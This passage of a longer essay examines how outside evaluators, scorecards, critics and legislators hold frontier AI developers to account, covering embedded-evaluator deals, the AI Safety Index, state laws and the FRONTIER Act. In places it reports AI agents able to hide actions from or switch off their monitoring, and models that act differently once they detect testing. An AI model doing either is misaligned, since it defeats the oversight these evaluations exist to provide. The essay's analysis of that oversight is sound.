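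OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They say they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but their admission shows how depending on a company for access can influence a report even when the company asks for nothing, because an evaluator that hopes to return has its own reasons to be careful about what it publishes.

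A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and a law to compel it if companies refused. This is a fair standard for a mature system, but in August 2026 the realistic alternative to accepting OpenAI's terms was probably to have only OpenAI's own account.

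### The UK AI Security Institute

A government tester avoids some of this dependence. The state funds the British institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The institute can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks and take its findings directly to ministers. But it relies on developers for access to their systems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the British and American institutes as voluntary.

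In its 2024 account of its approach, the institute said it would not declare any system safe and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. It also planned to publish only selected results and to keep some methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for the tests. This role is close to that of Pielke's arbiter, although the institute chooses many of its own questions.

The institute's early publications varied in how useful they were to outsiders. In May 2024 it reported on five models from major developers. Several answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctoral training, and all five gave harmful answers after fairly simple attempts to get around their safeguards. Ministers could learn from the results that safeguards were weak across the industry, but customers could not use them to avoid the worst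 product because the institute identified the models only by colour.

In November 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published a joint evaluation that named the model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers had tried it before release and could get past its built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic could have acted on the results before the launch, but everyone else learned of them from the public report four weeks after it.

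### The International AI Safety Report 2026

Bengio's group advises many governments at once and needs no developer's permission to publish. It released the second edition of its report in February 2026, with the British institute as its secretariat. The group assesses published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers and governments might manage those risks, but it doesn't test models itself.

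One of their conclusions is that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from ordinary use. A model may therefore behave well during a test and differently afterwards, so a developer could grant generous access before release and still get a misleading result. This is a reason to examine how models behave during training and inside the company, which requires much deeper access than a conventional test.

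The report also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. The report leaves this choice to governments, as Pielke would expect of an arbiter or a broker. It falls short of full brokering because it doesn't compare complete policies, such as a licensing law and a moratorium, or work out what each would cost.

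Its independence also has limits. The authors control the text but depend on developers for much of the evidence about the newest models. They must also decide which risks to cover. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced capabilities, and AI ethics researchers could reasonably object that this choice shapes ministers' priorities before anyone makes a recommendation.

### The embedded-evaluator pledges

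An embedded evaluator works within a developer and has continuing access to its models and staff. When Amodei called for slower development on 12 September 2026, he promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's. They would be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI the same day, and his company later said assessors should have "editorial independence". On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined the two companies in the White House accord, which included independent evaluations, though not necessarily by embedded evaluators.

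The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew would decide what to publish, but it would comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over whole reports.

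By December, the two companies had announced these arrangements:

| Developer | Evaluator | Task | People or time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Six researchers | No company veto; redactions only in listed categories |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Named as the first embedded evaluator | Not announced | Still under discussion in October |
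| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Not announced | After redaction of confidential material |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
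| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not announced | Some findings; mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to its pledge. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as colleagues. It can ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR can publicly dispute whether a removal was justified. METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Organisations in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need permission to publish.

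Faculty's appointment is harder to reconcile with independence. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, and it falls well short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations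 with employees who are not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to add people, and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI dictated different terms to each assessor and kept the final say over much of what they investigate.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi says the programme's most important gap is that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible. That seems right. Apollo's task is particularly ambitious, and six people can learn more in four months than three could in six days. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes Apollo's right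 to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

Formal access may be worth little if employees are afraid to speak openly to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who followed the dispute may now hesitate to tell an assessor anything that isn't on the agreed list.

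### When only the company may know

Suppose an evaluator finds that AI agents a developer already uses internally can switch off the system that monitors them. The evaluator's contract allows a full report to the company but forbids any public mention without the company's consent. The company promises a fix but gives no date and keeps using the agents. The evaluator then has to decide whether to publish anyway.

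Real contracts have come fairly close to the invented case. METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact the summary and not to disclose the redactions independently. Unlike the company in the invented case, OpenAI reported repairs and let the evaluators publish something.

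One argument for publishing is that the people at risk never agreed to the contract. The company profits from the agents while others would bear much of the harm, so it may wait longer to disclose a risk than they would want. Silence can also mislead people who know that a respected evaluator has access, because they will assume it would warn them.

But publication might teach an attacker how to use the flaw. The evaluator might also be wrong, particularly after a short investigation that relied on AI analysis. A breach of contract could bring a lawsuit and end the evaluator's access at this company and at others that hear about it. Dangers that the evaluator would have found next year might then go unnoticed.

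Evaluators can defend silence on these last grounds only while the company acts on private warnings, because their access is worth much less once it stops. Suppose the company fixes 80% of the dangers it hears about privately and would fix 95% of those that became public, and that nobody else would find the dangers this evaluator finds. Publishing then raises the chance of a repair by 15 percentage points. If publishing also prevents the evaluator from making two later discoveries, each with an 80% chance of repair, it makes sense only if the present danger is more than ten times as serious as each of the later ones. But if the company fixes only 10% of what it hears privately, publishing raises the chance of a repair by 85 points, and the evaluator gives up only a 10% chance of repair on each of the two later dangers.

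The evaluator also has options between silence and full publication. It could press the company's board, ask to inform a government institute in confidence, or withdraw and say publicly that it can no longer vouch for the work. If many lives were in immediate danger and the company would not act, the best choice would probably be to warn an authority that could intervene, contract or no contract, and to keep the technical details out of public view. It would be much better to settle this before the work starts:

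| Contract term | What the evaluator could do | Closest existing example |
|---|---|---|
| Right to disclose redactions | Tell readers that something important is missing | Apollo's terms with OpenAI |
| Short list of permitted redactions | Publish the conclusion without trade secrets | METR's terms with Anthropic |
| Fixed delay | Publish after, say, 90 days even if the company objects | OpenAI's 90-day aim for flaws that outsiders report |
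| Outside recipient | Tell a named public body immediately | OpenAI's policy on flaws in other firms' software |
| Right to retest | Report whether the repair works | None in the cases above |

The last three terms would remove most of the dilemma. A public body would learn of the danger at once, the company would have time to fix it, and everyone would eventually learn what the danger was and whether the fix had worked. The right to disclose redactions helps less on its own, since readers would know that something was missing but not whether to worry.

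Software companies already use similar rules, though OpenAI's are stricter for outsiders than for itself. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, outsiders who find a flaw in OpenAI's systems must keep the details confidential until the company authorises their release. It aims to do so within 90 days, but nothing becomes public automatically if it misses that target. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, the *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) allows it in certain circumstances to inform third parties or the public without the other firm's consent. An evaluator could reasonably ask OpenAI for the same right.

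The company could refuse and hire a less demanding evaluator. The evaluators' open letter on conflicts of interest suggests that they could also agree on minimum terms for publication, though a new evaluator that needed the work might still accept weaker ones. A law requiring audits could impose the same terms on every developer, including those that would never have invited an evaluator.

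## The expert as critic: checking promises and seeking binding rules

A critic avoids the evaluator's dilemma by signing no contract. She works from public evidence, so the company can't edit her report or end her access, but she usually sees only what it has chosen to publish. Her method has four steps:

1. Find a promise that a company has made in public, and keep a copy in case the company rewrites it.
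2. Turn the promise into a question that two people would answer the same way after reading the same documents.
3. Publish the answer with the evidence.
4. Name whoever should respond, and say what would count as putting things right.

A critic can check whether a company kept a promise only if the promise is specific. Obsolete could show that Anthropic had dropped its commitment on ASL-4 because the 2023 policy specified what the company would do and by when. Nobody could check the extinction statement in the same way. Without a promise, a critic can still argue that a company is reckless, but she has to defend her own standard as well as her facts, and the company can reject that standard.

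### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limits. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The White House did not set up a way to check what the companies did.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording, and applied each to all 16 companies. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the question described. Two of the four researchers each scored all 480 question-company pairs separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

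The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical settings a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17% on weight security and its results section gives 22.9%, but the higher figure is impossible because the other five companies got at most two points out of three, which can't lift the average above 21%.

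The scores can understate or overstate how well companies kept their commitments. A zero means that a company did not show it had kept its word, though it may still have kept it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security. Some scores are also too high. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio got the points automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting abuse there.

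Much of the difficulty in scoring the promises came from their wording. Companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for instance, so the researchers had to invent a test for this. Their two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the pairs, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

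They did not ask the companies to respond. MIT Technology Review had asked the first seven signatories a year earlier, and six answered. The magazine found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information, which broadly matches the later scores. Neither exercise could show whether the promises changed anything. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway because it helps sell the product.

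### The AI Safety Index

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June, so it does not cover the later break-in at Hugging Face. The institute's staff compile the evidence, and a panel of seven experts then grades each company in six areas. Each expert decides how to weight the indicators. The final score is the average of the grades on the American scale, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

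| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

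The panel can penalise a company for poor conduct even when its documents look good, which the yes-or-no study could not do. But outsiders cannot reproduce the grades, because the institute keeps each expert's marks confidential and the weights are a matter of judgement. The institute also campaigns, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed its call to prohibit superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered its questionnaire. Stuart Russell, a panellist, signed that call, and another panellist, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which lobbies for AI laws. A reader who opposes a ban could reasonably discount the overall grades and still use the evidence behind them.

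Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) inferred that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The institute also gives each company a list of things to fix. It wants OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its safety advisers, and Anthropic to restore the pledge it dropped in February, which Anthropic had not done by December. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire, a modest change in conduct, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. But laws in California and Europe required such frameworks by then, so the index deserves little of the credit. Some companies ignore the exercise. When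 Reuters asked xAI about the previous edition, xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", apparently automatically.

Evidence from an older scorecard suggests that such indexes may work mainly through other people who use their findings. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 review of the Corporate Accountability Index, which has graded technology and telecoms companies since 2015. Interviews with companies and campaign groups showed that the index gave social movements clear, newsworthy facts to use.

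### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies promised to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models, including what part governments and other outsiders play. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Google published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report at the end of April.

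That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitment. They asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside bodies that had tested each model. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had carried out safety checks on Gemini 2.5.

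The dispute arose because the Seoul text set no deadline and did not say whether it covered experimental releases, and Google had called the March version "experimental". The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the promise's purpose, since people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. But they could not point to a deadline Google had missed, and their first two requests would have set one.

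In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a model card and a separate report on severe risks, and named several outside testers. This was close to what the letter had asked for. The letter may have helped, but EU rules requiring documentation of new models had also taken effect that August, and researchers and journalists had criticized Google for months before any parliamentarian signed.

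### From SB 1047 to Illinois

Audits like these depend on companies making promises and not withdrawing or weakening them later. Many critics therefore want legislators to set the requirements instead. One such request, for mandatory checks by outside auditors, shows how much a proposal can change before it becomes law.

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. Encode, Economic Security Project Action and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped to draft and promote it. SB 1047 was far more specific than the Center's 2023 extinction statement. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or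 $500 million in damage, protect whistleblowers, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

Among researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors also opposed it. Opponents feared that developers who publish their models openly would be liable for what others did with them. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. In August, partly at Anthropic's request, legislators dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

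Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which is open to the same objection because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. His stated reason for the veto therefore can't have been decisive. SB 1047's liability rules and the strength of the opposition probably mattered more.

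After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Li and two others, to report on frontier AI policy. The report's lead writer was Rishi Bommasani, one of the four researchers behind the White House audit. In June 2025 the group recommended more disclosure, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Wiener already had a narrower bill, SB 53, before the legislature, and he rewrote it to follow the report. His July version would have required outside audits starting in 2030, but that clause was removed before the final vote.

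SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plans, whistleblower protections and incident reports, but dropped the duty to take reasonable care, the shutdown requirement and the audits. One provision is very useful to critics because it requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to follow the safety plan it writes and publishes. The attorney general can enforce this with fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

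Within weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project tried this. In February 2026 it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Whichever side is right, if companies can be fined only for breaking clear promises, their lawyers will prefer vague ones unless someone else sets a minimum for what the plans must contain.

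New York and Illinois went further than California in some respects:

| Law | Main duties besides a published safety plan | Independent audits | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Reasonable care; ability to shut down; incident reports within 72 hours | Every year from 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Follow the plan; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None | In force since January 2026 |
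| RAISE Act, New York | Similar to SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours; a state oversight office | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Safeguards against catastrophic risk | Every year from 2028 | Enacted in 2026 |

The New York legislature first passed a much stronger RAISE Act, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would replace most of it with language like California's. The final version keeps SB 1047's 72-hour deadline. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). California has no such office because legislators cut it from SB 1047.

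Illinois became the first state to require the audits. Broadband Breakfast also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic helped negotiate the bill. The request for audits took about two years to become law, in a different state and with a start date two years later than the one in Wiener's first bill. The audits check whether a developer complies with its own safeguards, so a developer with weak safeguards could pass.

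### The EU code of practice

The European Union began with binding law. Its AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act left the details of how to comply to a code of practice.

The European Commission's AI Office handed the drafting to independent experts, most of them academics, who chaired four working groups. Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, campaign groups and others could comment on the drafts. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July 2025, about two months late.

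The code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, and a company that refuses has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Drafting the code gave experts more influence than advising would have, because regulators would apply their text as the standard.

Participants disagreed about at least three things, including which risks developers must always assess. The final list has four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Civil society groups objected that dangers to fundamental rights, such as large-scale discrimination, had ended up in a weaker category. This continued an old dispute between safety and ethics researchers, but now the outcome had legal consequences.

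Outside evaluation was just as contentious. The final code requires independent evaluators for the most powerful models, but excuses a developer that can show its model is as safe as one already assessed, or that can't find qualified evaluators. The second exemption is generous because the field has so few qualified evaluators. In a third dispute, over access, two watchdog groups complained that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants could only submit comments and join large online meetings.

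OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act. Signing has so far been a weak guide to conduct, since Mistral came last in the 2026 AI Safety Index. But the panel graded Mistral before August 2026, when the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine developers.

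### The FRONTIER Act

The audit request reached the US Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), they later divided it into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July with two more members from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

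The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
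- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation", which can see unredacted records at any time and judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

The top tier goes beyond the Illinois audits because the verifier would assess the safeguards themselves as well as compliance with them. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A preliminary order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

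The bill's definition of "good enough" is its weakest part. The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases and add trillions to the economy could use that test to justify a very large risk, and the people exposed to the risk may not be the ones who benefit.

Most of the political argument has been about states' power to regulate. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law it targeted. The bill was narrower than the June draft, which would have blocked state laws about model development for three years. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that safety advocates and labour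 groups criticised that block. The introduced bill still did not meet one of the conditions in the September letter to the Senate, whose signatories wanted states to keep the right to go further.

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan proposed changes. Federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place "to create a federal floor", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Officials could also order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

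#### Prospects after the elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. It would need four Republicans if every Democrat voted for it. But President Trump opposes binding rules and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could get that many votes. He sees better chances for popular measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and for provisions attached to spending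 or defence bills that a president can't easily reject.

Three serious bills were competing by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence before each release, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

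The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no consensus among legislators on which ideas would make it into a final bill or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Some form of auditing may begin without Congress, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. However, an instruction from one administration is easier to withdraw than a statute is to repeal.

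### Who carries research to legislators?

Some people who lobby for AI safety laws think that researchers write too many papers and spend too little time with legislators. They reason that a paper affects a developer only if someone turns its idea into statutory language, someone explains it to a legislator's staff, and the legislator wins enough votes. A paper that compares five approaches to auditing has no effect if nobody does this work, and a sixth approach adds very little if few people do it. On this view, many researchers should become advocates, and most of the rest should work on questions that arise in actual bills.

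The advocates add that congressional offices often lack basic information that a conversation could provide, without new research. For example, some staff did not know that existing whistleblower laws left employees of AI developers largely unprotected.

The history of the audit clause supports much of this. The California experts' report influenced SB 53 because Wiener had a pending bill and was willing to rewrite it. Brundage and colleagues' paper on auditing came from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also employs a director of US policy, Nat Purser, to argue for compulsory audits in Washington. The FRONTIER Act is perhaps the best example. Obernolte and Trahan could introduce it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in because they had published a draft seven weeks earlier.

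Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a rival bill introduced the same day, shows why the drafting needs people who understand the technology. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down a dangerous system, but Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that made it topical. The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the break-in, since its definition of a critical incident includes loss of control and its emergency powers extend to internal use.

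The argument is weaker as an account of why legislators act. Wiblin thinks the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and neither was the work of lobbyists. Many more meetings that spring might not have had the same effect. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that after the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, pressed for new language on containing AI systems and for a committee vote in September.

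Research also supplies things that an advocate can't simply make up, such as a defensible computing threshold or a method for auditors to use. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act now, verifiers would have to decide whether a model's safeguards were adequate, but nobody yet has a reliable way to do that for a model that can detect testing.

Direct legislative work also has drawbacks. American charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety has a separate political arm. A researcher who argues for a bill becomes an advocate in Pielke's sense, and opponents may then treat her next technical finding as part of the campaign. It seems sensible for some people to specialise in drafting and persuasion while others keep testing models, as long as they talk to each other. Wiblin wants the drafters to start now because he expects another shocking incident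 to make Congress suddenly willing to act, and the legislators acting then will know much less about AI than those who work on it today.

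## Speaking publicly from inside a developer

Legislators and outside critics depend on people who have seen the newest models, most of whom work for the companies that build them. These employees know about internal tests, unreleased systems and arguments over what to do with them. They are also bound by contracts and have shares and careers to protect, which affects what they say in public and how much others can infer from their silence.

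### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation people depend on gets worse, some leave (exit) and others stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and often more likely to complain, because they still hope the organisation will improve.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI and then called the global race towards human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, 2025). Evan Hubinger spoke out while working at Anthropic. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the company on 8 September 2026, Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).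 Some researchers who would welcome a worldwide moratorium stay at Anthropic out of loyalty. They think that if the race is going to continue, Anthropic should have more influence over it than its rivals do.

Hirschman noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first and those who remain complain less. A developer that loses its most worried safety staff may therefore face less internal opposition. But voice also works better when managers believe the people complaining might leave.

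He was also suspicious of people who stay too long. Officials in President Johnson's government who doubted the Vietnam War often kept their posts because they thought policy would be worse without them. Their colleagues came to treat them as resident dissenters, listened politely and carried on as before. A safety researcher could end up in the same position without noticing.

But people who leave a company still face a danger that affects the whole world. Hirschman thought people who can't escape an organisation's effects have a reason to resign and keep arguing from outside, as Adler and Coxon did.

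### Should staff who favour a ban say so?

In 2025, some people worried about extinction argued that company safety researchers who privately favour a ban on the most dangerous AI should support one publicly. They were not asking anyone to resign or to endorse a ban against their own judgement. A researcher could keep helping her company compete while saying that she would prefer everyone to stop, much as American officials during the Cold War built warheads and negotiated limits on them at the same time. The argument has four premises:

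1. Many safety researchers at frontier developers think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or loss of control, and would prefer a coordinated halt.
2. Their silence misleads policymakers about how dangerous the situation is.
3. Public statements would correct this.
4. The personal and professional cost is worth bearing.

#### How many agree?

The first premise is hard to check because it concerns people who have kept quiet. Several employees responded to the argument by supporting a ban or a long moratorium, while others rejected one. An objection from within OpenAI was that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits. Some staff would support banning only systems known to be dangerous. Others favoured regulation but, like the supporters of conditional pauses in 2023, thought it better to stop later.

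The number who agree also depends on the wording. A milder statement was popular, which said that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe is bad and that coordinating to avoid this would be good. But someone who opposes any government ban, or who expects researchers to solve the safety problem in time, could accept that statement. A politician who counted such statements as support for a ban would overestimate that support.

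#### Does silence mislead anyone?

Supporters of speaking out think that policymakers see experts working at AI developers and conclude that the risk must be manageable. A warning about catastrophic risk can also mislead if the speaker leaves out that she would rather all developers stopped. A minister might take the warning as a request for a larger research budget, or as a reason to help the most careful company win.

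Sceptics replied that politicians have already heard from Geoffrey Hinton and other famous scientists and know that experts disagree, which a few more names wouldn't change. One sceptic would have been shocked if more than 50 employees, out of thousands, had publicly called for a stop. Supporters thought that a dozen respected people at one company could make calling for a stop respectable among their colleagues, and perhaps eventually let their chief executive do it too. They also reported that some politicians, on hearing about extinction risk, ask whether the experts themselves want to stop. Hinton can't answer that for the people still doing the work.

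Events since then have weakened the sceptics' case somewhat. The employees' letter of July 2026 attracted more than a thousand signatures, though it asked for much less than a ban. Two months later, a resignation post by Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher with little public profile, drew more than 125 million views. Rob Wiblin thought it was one of the two events that had done most to build support in Congress. So one more voice can matter. But Coxon had quit his job, and he did so weeks after the public learned about the attack on Hugging Face. An employee who mentions a ban at the end of a podcast would probably get much less attention.

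#### What if a ban is politically impossible?

Many of the sceptics thought governments would not agree to a ban, or would implement it badly if they did. They preferred to save their credibility for proposals that might pass. Some also worried that early calls for a halt would make later ones less believable.

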